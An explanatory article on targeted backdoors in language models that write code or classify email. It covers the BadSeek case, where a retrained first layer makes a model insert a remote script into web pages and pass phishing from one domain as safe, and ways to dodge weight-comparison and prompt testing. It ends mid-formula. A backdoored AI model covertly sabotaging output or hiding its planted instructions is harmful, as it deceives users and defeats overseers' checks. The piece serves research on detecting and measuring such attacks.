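# Targeted backdoors in code-generating and email-classifying language models

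## What is a targeted backdoor in a language model?

A targeted backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a language model produce a particular harmful output when a particular cue appears in the input. Researchers call the cue the trigger and the harmful output the payload. When the trigger is absent, the model works normally. A coding assistant with such a backdoor might write sound programs for most users but add a security hole to programs it writes for one company's staff. An email filter might catch phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords and other sensitive data) as well as competing filters do, but mark every message from one sender as safe.

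The rule is stored in the model's weights, which are the numbers (often billions) that determine what text the model produces for a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one job. Developers save the weights in a file called a checkpoint, and a person who opens it sees only numbers. Some developers publish their checkpoints, and anyone can then download such an open-weight model, run it, fine-tune it and pass on the altered copy.

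An application's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text, such as telling the model that it is sorting a company's mail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that these instructions are part of what the model reads. Changing them does not change the model's weights. An attacker can put a rule into the weights by placing harmful examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning, or by directly editing the weights of a finished model.

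### Two operations and two conditions

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, defined a backdoor as a pair of operations. Their models were small by today's standards and did one job, predicting the name of a function from the code inside it, but the definition carries over to larger ones. The trigger operation, t, takes an ordinary input x and adds the trigger to it, giving t(x). The target operation, r, takes the correct output y and turns it into the output that the attacker wants, r(y). If F stands for the trained model, the backdoor works on an input when

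F(t(x)) = r(y)

and its success rate is the probability that this equation holds for an input drawn at random from those the model normally handles. To install the backdoor, the attacker mixes poisoned pairs, t(x) with r(y), into a larger number of ordinary pairs, x with y. From the mixture the model learns the job and the exception together.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi call a target static if it is the same for every input. Their example is a malware classifier that labels every program containing the trigger as safe. A phishing filter that labels every triggered email as safe also has a static target. A dynamic target depends on what the correct output would have been. They imagine a model that describes code in English and, on triggered inputs, adds a false assurance about the code before an otherwise correct description. A coding model that writes the requested program but adds a flaw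 when triggered also has a dynamic target. They considered dynamic targets potentially more dangerous, which is easy to understand for code because the victim still gets a program that does what they wanted.

A backdoor has to meet two conditions. The payload must appear when the trigger is present, which the equation covers, and the model must perform as a clean model would on all other inputs. Without the second condition, an email filter that called all mail safe would count as backdoored, because it would have a perfect success rate on triggered mail. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two conditions for current large language models. Since free-form text rarely has a single correct y, experimenters check whether the payload appears and report how often it does so with the trigger (attack success rate) and without it (leakage).

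Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. A company that tests a model on a thousand of its own tasks will see normal results unless one of those tasks happens to contain the trigger.

### What "targeted" adds

Security researchers use "targeted" in two senses. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, defines a targeted attack as one that pushes the model towards an output the attacker chose in advance. An untargeted attack only needs the output to be wrong. NIST uses the word for poisoning that changes a model's output on a small number of chosen samples. "Targeted" can therefore refer to a specific payload or a specific victim, and a backdoor can have either or both. One that adds a particular flaw to any program whose request contains a nonsense word has a specific payload but no specific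 victim. If a backdoor makes a model generally careless whenever a certain firm's name comes up, it has a specific victim, but its payload is not very specific. The coding assistant that sabotages one company's programs with a chosen flaw has both a specific payload and a specific victim.

NIST lists targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks because a backdoor responds to a pattern that the attacker can add to many inputs. In language models, the two can overlap. One of NIST's examples of targeted poisoning is a model that gives degenerate answers to queries containing a particular trigger word, and this behavior is a backdoor under Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's definition.

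### Kinds of trigger

Almost any feature of the input that a model can detect can serve as a trigger. For example, the trigger could be a fixed string, the word "marmalade", and the payload a harmless line about cats that the model adds to the end of its answer whenever the request contains that word. An attacker can also require several strings together, such as "marmalade" in the system prompt and "teapot" in the question. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, notes that this sharply reduces accidental activations.

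Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used pieces of dead code as triggers. Dead code never runs, so it doesn't change the program's behaviour. They either inserted the same piece into every poisoned example or drew a piece for each example at random from a small grammar. They expected the random version to be harder to plant, but it worked almost as well as the fixed one, so a trigger can evidently be a pattern with many wordings.

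If the trigger were a date, the cats would appear only in December. The model has to get the date from text in the system prompt or from something the input mentions. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) lists 2024 work by Price and colleagues that used future events, meaning events later than the model's training data, as the trigger. The trigger can also be a writing style, so that the cats appear when someone asks about train times in Shakespearean English but not in plain English. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on backdoors triggered by Biblical, Shakespearean and poetic styles. The meaning of the context can be a trigger too, so that any question about gardening activates the backdoor, whatever words it uses.

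Papers use different names for these kinds, so anyone comparing papers has to look at the examples rather than the labels. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a trigger syntactic if it depends on particular words and semantic if it depends on meaning. *Lethe* uses "syntax" to mean sentence structure, and calls backdoors that respond to structure or meaning "triggerless", although they do have triggers.

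### Who supplies the trigger

An email filter reads text that the attacker wrote, so a phisher can put the trigger in the message. The phisher can choose something that no honest correspondent would write by accident, such as an odd string or a domain that only the phisher controls. NIST points out that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it will disturb ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

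The victim of a backdoored coding assistant writes most of its input, so the attacker can't control how requests are worded. The trigger has to be something that occurs in them naturally, such as the name of a library, the project a file belongs to, or the kind of program the user wants. A rare trigger may never come up, while a common one delivers the payload to many people, any of whom might notice it. However, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more once the model is in use.

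Wang and colleagues make the same division, between backdoors "triggered by attacker" and "triggered by user", but they also assign a victim to each type. The victim is the model's provider when the attacker supplies the trigger, and the users when they supply it themselves. Phishing doesn't fit this scheme, because the attacker supplies the trigger but the victim is whoever opens the email. It therefore seems better to treat the source of the trigger and the identity of the victim as separate questions.

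With code, an attacker might also control only part of the model's input. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) points out that coding assistants draw on open files, imported modules and pasted snippets as well as the request. An attacker who cannot change the request might still be able to put a trigger in a module that the programmer imports.

### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

Harm caused by a backdoor would disappear if someone swapped the model's weights for a clean set and kept the input the same. This test distinguishes backdoors from several similar attacks.

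Prompt injection still works when a clean model replaces the backdoored one. NIST defines it as an attack on the way applications join untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted party. The model receives both in one stream and may follow the wrong one. In *Hidden in the Comments*, the planted text is an instruction to write insecure code, and a model nobody has tampered with follows it. A backdoor trigger need not contain an instruction; the word "marmalade", for example, has no effect on a clean model.

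Jailbreaks also work on clean weights. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a prompt to get past the model's restrictions. But a jailbreak can be the payload of a backdoor. NIST describes poisoned models in which a trigger phrase lifts the restrictions for any request.

Backdoors are most similar to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a normally trained model gets them wrong. For example, a phisher might reword a message until the filter passes it. The phisher looks for a weakness that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor attacker adds one deliberately. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, calls them the "intentional counterpart" of adversarial examples. Both attacks can use the same alterations, and Chen and colleagues list variable names and dead code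 as both triggers and adversarial changes. A strange variable name in a program therefore does not show which attack was used.

Like a backdoor, untargeted poisoning changes the model's weights, but it has no trigger. NIST describes an early attack in which researchers filled the spam in a filter's training data with words from legitimate mail, causing the filter to flag more legitimate mail as spam. Such attacks lower overall performance, which ordinary monitoring usually detects.

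Malware in a model file is also different from a targeted backdoor. Some checkpoint file formats can carry program code that runs when someone loads the file, so the code does its harm before the model reads any prompt. Scanners can look for this code as they do in any download. NIST accepts that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but says poisoned models need new methods.

A backdoor in ordinary software is a piece of program code, such as a login check that accepts a secret password. A reviewer can in principle find the responsible line by reading the source code, but a language model's backdoor is in its weights, which contain no such line. A backdoored coding model's payload may itself be an ordinary software backdoor, written into the code the model generates.

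### Hard cases

Suppose an insider adds a sentence to the system prompt of a company's email filter, telling it that mail from a certain domain is safe. The staff would see exactly what they would see with a backdoor, but by the definition used here this is not one, because the weights are clean and deleting the sentence fixes the problem. Some researchers use a broader definition. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, for example, counts work by Xiang and colleagues (2024) that hides the rule in the prompt. Yan and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to respond, on a chosen topic, as if an attacker's sentence were in the prompt. In that case the rule is in the weights, so the prompt contains no sentence to delete.

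A harder case comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security vendor studied DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 different system prompts, most of which named a client for the code. With no client named, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, although none of this was relevant to the tasks.

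That looks like a meaning trigger with insecure code as the payload, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It guesses that training for political conformity gave these names negative associations, which then affected the model's programming. If so, this doesn't meet the definition of a targeted backdoor, because no attacker chose the payload. The rise of eight percentage points also fits a planted rule poorly, since it shows up only as an average over many programs. The measurements are somewhat uncertain too. Another language model did the grading, with 91% accuracy on 85 programs that a person had also scored, and the Tibet prompt differs from the baseline in both the place and the industrial setting.

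*SecDrift* (2026) found that naming an economic sector in the prompt had no consistent effect on the security of the code, while the choice of model did. This barely tests CrowdStrike's claim, because sectors are not political groups and DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43% of the prompts.

The same model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the code. CrowdStrike ran the weights without an outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. CrowdStrike cannot establish whether DeepSeek trained the model to refuse on purpose. If it did, the behavior nearly fits the definition, with the topic as the trigger and the refusal as the payload. Many people would call that censorship and not a backdoor. The difference is presumably whether the maker hid the rule from the people who rely on the model, which neither t nor r captures.

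An investigator also cannot reliably tell from the weights where a rule came from. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the training data.

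## How did BadSeek tamper with both code and email verdicts?

Shrivu Shankar created BadSeek by altering Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 7.6 billion weights. He described the method in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) and released the model in February 2025 with a website where anyone could try it. When asked to act as a web developer, BadSeek wrote the page the user requested but added a reference to a script on Shankar's own domain. Any browser that opens the page fetches and runs the script, so the domain's owner can decide later what the page does to its visitors. When asked to screen emails, the same checkpoint classified any message from that domain as safe, however malicious the content.

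Shankar built the model while people were arguing about whether DeepSeek-R1 was safe to use. Many of them thought an open-weight model posed little risk because anyone can run it offline. In *Show HN*, which he posted on the forum Hacker News as sshh12, he said the belief that nothing can go wrong with a locally run model had inspired the project.

### Three risks from an untrusted model

Shankar divides the risks of using someone else's model into infrastructure, inference and embedded risks. Infrastructure risk arises because anyone who chats with a model on another party's server sends that party data. Shankar considers this one of the main worries about DeepSeek's free website and app. Running the model on one's own servers mostly removes this risk.

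Inference risk is the risk that the software and files needed to run a model contain ordinary malware. Shankar says that insecure file formats such as Python's pickle have made such attacks fairly common. Some Hacker News readers thought this was out of date because most publishers of language models now use Safetensors, a format designed to avoid the problem. Others replied that pickle is still common for other kinds of machine-learning model, and that many published examples configure the loading software to run any code that comes with a model.

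Shankar uses the term "embedded risk" for harmful behaviour in a model's weights, which remains after a user has dealt with the other two risks. BadSeek isolates this risk well because its weights run on the same code as the original model, and Shankar's model card, *Backdoored Model*, shows that he released them in Safetensors. A company could therefore run BadSeek offline with software it trusts and still get the script in its web pages. Microsoft made a similar distinction in 2026, describing a language model as weights plus the code that runs them and warning that both may be tampered with.

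### An instruction that appears nowhere in the text

A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different parts of the text and passes a new set of numbers, called hidden states, to the next. Every layer after the first receives only hidden states, so if the first layer misrepresents the system prompt, the later layers have no access to the original.

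Shankar wrote pairs of system prompts. Both prompts in a pair described the same job, such as screening email, but one added a rule that favoured his domain. He ran the prompt with the rule through the original first layer and recorded the resulting hidden states. Then he retrained that layer until the prompt without the rule produced roughly the same hidden states. He left the other layers' weights unchanged.

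The method is easier to see in symbols. Let s be the ordinary system prompt, s* the prompt with the extra rule, and u the user's text. Let A be the original first layer, B the retrained one, and R everything after it. The training aims for

B(s, u) ≈ A(s*, u)

and because R is the same in both models, if the match is close enough then

R(B(s, u)) ≈ R(A(s*, u)).

The left-hand side is what BadSeek writes without the extra rule in its prompt, and the right-hand side is what the clean model would write with that rule included. Shankar compares the layers to players in a game of telephone where the first mishears the message and the others pass it on faithfully.

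Shankar needed no examples of malicious output because the clean model could already add a script to a page or exempt a sender from suspicion when told to. He only had to make it behave as though it had been told. His training data contained no sabotaged web pages and no phishing emails labeled "safe", whereas Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's method needs poisoned pairs. Yan and colleagues' 2024 work had much the same aim as Shankar's, training models to answer as if an attacker's sentence were in the prompt.

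He also set two limits to make the attack more believable. BadSeek could have no added parts, such as an adapter, that would distinguish it from the original model, and most of the weights had to stay unchanged to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. He met both limits by retraining only the first layer.

The same technique worked for code and email because it plants an instruction, which can be anything the clean model is able to follow. The later layers classify the email or place the script in the web page, just as they would under a genuine instruction, so the first layer doesn't need to be able to do either. In the email task, Shankar's domain is the trigger, which the sender supplies, and the payload is always the same verdict. In web development, the domain is part of the payload, and the trigger is the developer's role together with a request for a web page, both of which come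 from the victim's side.

The model card lists 73 pairs of prompts, only one of which is about screening email for phishing. Many of the others give the domain a similar exemption in a different job, such as fraud detection, malware scanning or content moderation. Several of the coding roles get a script, while others get a rule to treat people with addresses at the domain as administrators. BadSeek is broader than the targeted backdoors defined earlier because it has many payloads and no particular victim. The payloads are connected by the domain they benefit.

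Most of the hidden prompts are also short rewrites of the ordinary ones, rather than full copies with a sentence added. One ordinary prompt includes instructions to make web components secure and follow best practices, and its hidden counterpart omits both. Training on such a pair could make the model's work in that role worse in ways unrelated to the domain. The training data therefore give some reason to doubt the claim in Shankar's announcement that BadSeek is identical to the original model except when the backdoor is active.

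### How strong the evidence is

Shankar reports that a reliable backdoor took fewer than 100 system-prompt examples and 30 minutes on one A6000 workstation graphics processor. He combined each system prompt with many ordinary user requests from a public dataset, so he trained the first layer on thousands of inputs, but an attacker would need to write only the short prompts. Alibaba had already paid to train the original model, which was the expensive part. I think the low cost is well supported, at least for a backdoor that works some of the time.

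It is unclear how often the backdoor works. The post shows examples but gives no attack success rate for either task, and the model card lists six test prompts without scores. None of them is a request to classify an email or write a plain web page. Three reuse a system prompt from the training list word for word, so even good scores on those would not show how well the backdoor works with a system prompt that a real company wrote.

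Two readers on Hacker News tried the web-page task. One copied the prompts from Shankar's post and found no reference to his domain in the code. That reader's system prompt is on the training list, including its spelling mistake, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the failure. The other reader asked for a simple login form and got the script, with a remark that the model had included it "as per your requirement", though the reader hadn't asked for it. The remark fits the mechanism, since the later layers were working from hidden states that did contain such a requirement. Two informal attempts can't establish how often the backdoor works, but they leave open whether it is "reliable".

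There are also no figures for leakage, such as the share of phishing emails from other domains that BadSeek wrongly passes as safe. Nor are there any for clean performance, which would require comparing BadSeek with the original model on standard programming tests. That comparison matters because simple backdooring methods often harm models so badly that nobody could deploy them, according to the LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*.

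*Can We Find Whether Models Have Been Backdoored* describes damage that may not occur in BadSeek, because Shankar left nearly all the layers unchanged, but he published no test that would settle this.

### Shankar's case against the obvious defences

Shankar acknowledges that the simplest check, asking BadSeek for its instructions, revealed the hidden ones. This also follows from the mechanism, because a clean model with the extra rule in its prompt will often recite the rule if asked. Shankar calls it trivial to train the model to recite the harmless prompt instead. That is plausible, but he didn't demonstrate it, and it would take training beyond the method he describes, which copies the clean model's tendency to recite the rule. He also claims that a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, could write out harmless reasoning and still produce malicious code. BadSeek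 is not a reasoning model, so it offers no evidence on this.

Another defence is to compare a suspect model's weights with those of the original. Shankar plotted the difference for a backdoored model and argued that nobody could tell from the numbers what the backdoor was for. An attacker could pass the changes off as a small improvement, or as rounding errors from quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. If the model's own developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean original to compare it with.

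Rounding would be a poor excuse for the changed weights in BadSeek, because rounding normally affects weights throughout a model and Shankar changed a single layer. Comparing the weights with the original model's would show at once which layer had changed, though not why, so Bild is wrong to say in *Model Behavior*, a trade article on the project, that the change was so small that this comparison was nearly impossible to use for detection. More recent work also casts doubt on Shankar's belief that reading the change was impossible. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, and Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered words belonging to most of the backdoors they planted in small models, although both also built attacks that defeated their own methods.

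Shankar doubts that code review would stop the harm, because a developer may run the code on a test machine before anyone reviews it. A subtler payload, such as a one-letter error in the name of a software package, could also be much harder to spot than a script from a strange domain. BadSeek's payload was conspicuous, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how often reviewers would miss a subtle one.

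Shankar objects to testing a model on large numbers of prompts because an attacker can tie the backdoor to one specific system prompt, which the tests may not include. Even if a tester found bad code, it would be hard to tell a planted flaw from an ordinary mistake. The logic is sound, but BadSeek is a weak example of it. Its 73 roles include the original model's default system prompt and several common programming jobs, so a tester who generated some web pages and searched them for unfamiliar domains would have a good chance of finding the script. Shankar describes a narrower backdoor that would survive mass testing, but he did not build it.

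He imagines such a backdoor in an attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. An intelligence agency would slip altered weights into a popular open-weight model, and the weights would have no harmful effect until a foreign military used the model with the right system prompt on a network cut off from the internet. He suggests this could happen within a few years, and says that nobody knows whether models like DeepSeek-R1 contain backdoors.

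### Reception

The project spread quickly among programmers and security specialists. The security writer Bruce Schneier linked to it in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025), a post on his blog Schneier on Security. He commented "Scary research" but did not test the model. Bild's article repeated Shankar's account without testing it either. Shankar took the public demonstration down on 8 March 2025 because of its cost, but he left the weights and code available, so other researchers could still take measurements he had not taken.

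Some Hacker News readers pointed out that the basic idea was old, and one cited a 2010 paper on attackers who corrupt a spam filter's training so that spam gets through. Several others mentioned Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", which describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it builds. One reader thought BadSeek was the worse problem because Thompson's attack has a fairly straightforward remedy. When another asked what users could do besides sticking to trusted sources, sshh12 replied that he had no good answer and that people have to trust the data and the provider at some point.

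## How is a backdoor measured?

Shankar published no rates for BadSeek. Describing a backdoor properly takes at least three: attack success rate, leakage and clean performance. As before, let F be the model and t(x) an ordinary input x with the trigger added. Let s be a scoring rule that gives 1 if the payload appears in an output and 0 if it doesn't. Let g be a rule that gives 1 if the output does the ordinary task correctly. For n test inputs,

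attack success rate = (1/n) Σ s(F(t(xᵢ)))

leakage = (1/n) Σ s(F(xᵢ))

clean performance = (1/n) Σ g(F(xᵢ))

*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) gives a special case of the first formula, in which the output must equal one predetermined answer.

No single one of these figures is enough to show that a backdoor exists. A filter that calls all mail safe can have a perfect attack success rate, and an unmodified model has little or no leakage and its full clean performance.

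A model can also leak very little and still have become worse at its job. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes code models that write vulnerable programs when the surrounding code has a certain layout. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the original model solved 85.4% at the first attempt, while five poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. The paper reports an average loss of 5.4%, but its figures give an average loss of about 6 percentage points on HumanEval and 7.6 on a second set, MBPP. Anyone who had the original model's scores could notice the drop.

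Papers also use the same name for different measures. Khilar uses "clean accuracy" for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of untriggered outputs that don't show the payload, which is one minus leakage, so a model that gets every answer wrong could still score 100%.

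### Scoring code

The hard part of using these formulas is defining s, the rule for deciding whether the payload is present. This is easy if the payload is a fixed string. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada trained models to add a harmless marker line that no correct repair would contain, so a text search is enough to detect it.

Vulnerabilities can take many forms, and a search pattern can find only the ones its author thought of. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) uses such patterns for two kinds of flaw. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, every baseline tool for reconstructing backdoors had a success rate of zero on almost every language model when scored by exact matching, so the researchers switched to a score for overlapping wording. Overlap scores can also be misleading. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation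 LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes cases where the complete vulnerable code was present but scored low on token overlap because the model had written harmless lines after it.

Static analysis tools check code for known vulnerable patterns without running it. They take little effort to run, but they miss many vulnerabilities. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two such tools with human review of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep found 54%. Semgrep labeled 60% of the programs secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, because its false alarms and missed vulnerabilities nearly cancelled out. Its labels matched theirs on only 65% of individual programs.

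Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, found even lower detection rates on SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with security tests. The analysers flagged 4.2% to 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. The analysers caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs on another benchmark, but its designers had selected the tasks because analysers flagged the solutions.

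Those flaws were accidental, whereas an experimenter who plants a known flaw can pick one that the analyser recognises. *Poison with Style* describes using CodeQL both to select the vulnerable training examples and to score the results. This makes the scoring consistent, but it measures only how often the model writes code that CodeQL flags, and another measure of security may give a different result. When Lunghi and colleagues used analysers to guide models towards safer code, the share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons on one benchmark, but a separate judge of security confirmed a significant gain in only two.

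Running the program is a more direct measure, since a security test can try to exploit the flaw. A second test has to check that the program works, because a server that won't start can't be exploited. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, the share of exploitable applications fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

Human review is slow, and its reliability depends on what the reviewers have to decide. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers whether each of 50 programs was secure. The engineers agreed on 33 programs, and one called 30 secure while the other called 17 secure. Their agreement score was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for a single named flaw in each program and scored 0.94. Backdoor experimenters know which flaw they planted, so they can ask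 reviewers the easier question of whether that flaw is present.

### Scoring phishing verdicts

The payload of an email backdoor is usually one word, so an experimenter can detect it by checking whether the model outputs the label "safe". But if half the triggered test emails are legitimate, a filter that classifies every email correctly will label half of them safe, and counting them all would give a 50% attack success rate. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) avoids this by counting only inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's target label. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) calls this measure the label flip rate.

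For phishing, it is the false-negative rate on triggered messages: the number of triggered phishing emails that the filter passes as safe, divided by the number of triggered phishing emails. Ordinary filters also miss some phishing, so the backdoor's effect is

false-negative rate with trigger − false-negative rate without trigger

and ideally the experimenter uses the same messages for both, adding the trigger to one copy of each. A filter that misses 30% of triggered phishing and 28% of the rest has shown hardly any sign of a backdoor. The filter's clean performance should include honest mail as well as untriggered phishing, since a filter that blocked everything would miss no phishing at all.

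The suspect and clean models must also have the same system prompt. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that language models acting as email agents can miss more than 97% of phishing under system prompts chosen to make them fail. If the prompts differed, a tester could mistake their effect for a backdoor.

### What a sound experiment needs

The original model should take the same test, including the triggered inputs. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed reporting the difference

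ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model)|

with both rates measured on the same triggered inputs. They worked with small text classifiers that are now long out of date, but the problem they found applies to any model. When the trigger was a literary style such as poetry, clean models gave the attacker's label on 79% to 91% of the triggered texts. Rewriting the texts as poetry had confused the classifiers or, in some cases, changed the meaning so that the attacker's label was correct. In one test the poisoned model's 90.0% looked impressive until they set it beside the clean model's 88.6%.

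Tests of code models need a comparison with an unpoisoned model, because code models write vulnerable programs even without poisoning. In *Poison with Style*, one poisoned model produced a file-access flaw on 12.8% of untriggered prompts, but the original model produced it on 29.3%, so the 12.8% doesn't show that the backdoor fires without its trigger. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), which studies planting bad code in the documents that a coding model looks up, also includes runs with no poison, because a vulnerable answer doesn't by itself show that poisoning caused it.

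A second baseline is a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples, which separates the effect of the poison from that of the fine-tuning. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained such a baseline for every configuration in their collection of about 800 backdoored models.

The test should also include triggered inputs that the model didn't see in training, or it may only measure memory. *Poison with Style* has three test sets, and this is how one model, poisoned to skip checks on its input, did on them:

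| Test set | Poisoned, trigger | Original, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Original, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scripts like the training data | 94.9% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Real scripts chosen to suit the flaw | 90.9% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Real scripts chosen at random | 46.8% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

In an abstract, a researcher could honestly report any figure in the first column as the attack success rate. The last figure may be the lowest partly because many random scripts have no natural place for the flaw.

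Near-miss inputs, which resemble the trigger but do not match it, show how specific a backdoor is to its trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar-looking but different trigger that do not produce the payload. Mada used C code from other operating systems as near-miss inputs. Without such inputs, a backdoor can look much narrower than it is. Hughes and colleagues planted one that responded to mentions of Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it at rates of up to 97%.

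They also replaced the trigger with random tokens. On one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, the planted trigger changed "unsafe" to "safe", but so did 97% of the random tokens.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. A single run's result may be due to chance, so Souly and colleagues trained each of their 24 main configurations with three seeds, 72 models in all, and reported the highest and lowest results alongside the averages.

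The experimenter also has to check how well the model does the ordinary task, both with and without the trigger. Mada scored the marker and the requested repair separately, so a model couldn't get full marks by inserting the marker into a broken patch. It also helps to look at several ordinary tests individually, because an average can hide a larger change in one of them. In Hughes and colleagues' models, average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average, but accuracy on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, changed by up to 10%.

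### What zero firings can show

Mada gave each model 328 prompts that had nothing to do with the Linux kernel, and none produced the marker. He reports the leakage as 0%, but a small leak could easily give the same result. If the true leakage is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no firings in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

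p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For n = 328 the limit is about 0.9%, or one prompt in 110. A team that made 10,000 requests a year at that rate would see about 90 stray payloads. Bringing the limit down to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 prompts without a firing.

The limit holds only for prompts like those in the test, and only if they are independent. Repeating a prompt on a model that always gives the same answer adds no evidence. In Mada's test of unseen kernel code, the marker appeared for all 463 prompts, but the prompts came from only four files. If prompts from the same file succeed or fail together, the test effectively had four trials, and four successes out of four are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% on new files. That is the worst case, but treating the prompts as 463 independent trials overstates the evidence.

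*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports a larger leakage test, with 5,000 ordinary queries per configuration. Leakage was around 1% when the trigger was a single word and 0.1% when it was a combination of four or five. The 0.1% figure is still rough, because it means the backdoor fired only five times.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Mada knew what would set off his models. A buyer testing a downloaded model doesn't. Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the buyer tries 100,000 prompts chosen at random. The probability that at least one contains it is

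1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

The buyer would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of triggering the payload, and someone would still have to recognise it. If the scoring tool caught only a third of payloads, roughly CodeQL's rate for ordinary flaws in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, the 9.5% chance would drop to about 3%.

Ordinary benchmarks are far smaller than this. The three that Lunghi and colleagues used contain a total of 297 tasks. If those were random prompts, the chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger would be about 0.03%. They aren't random, and if the trigger is one company's private project, the chance is zero. Rerunning a benchmark doesn't help, because the questions are the same each time. Most benchmarks also don't test for a payload. Mada's models made the correct repair even when they added the marker, so they would get full marks on kernel code too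 if a benchmark only checked the repair. A good benchmark score is therefore almost no evidence against a targeted backdoor.

A tester is much more likely to hit the trigger if they can guess the target. If the trigger occurs in one of every hundred of a firm's own prompts, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. Mada therefore advises testing a model in the contexts an attacker would most want to reach.

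Another option is to try possible triggers one by one. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million outputs for one model. They had put the real trigger on the list, which a buyer who didn't know the trigger couldn't do. A search for two-token triggers would have to cover about 576 million pairs, and no list of tokens would include a trigger such as a writing style or a topic.

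### Why figures from different papers cannot be ranked

The formula for finding a rare trigger also shows how repeated tries can inflate a published success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to backdoors. If an attack works in 1% of tries and researchers count a success when any of 392 tries works, the success rate becomes 98%. The paper identifies a study that compared one method's result after 392 tries with a rival's result after one.

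Scoring errors distort comparisons as well. If a scorer recognises a share TPR of real payloads and wrongly reports a share FPR of harmless outputs, then on average

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

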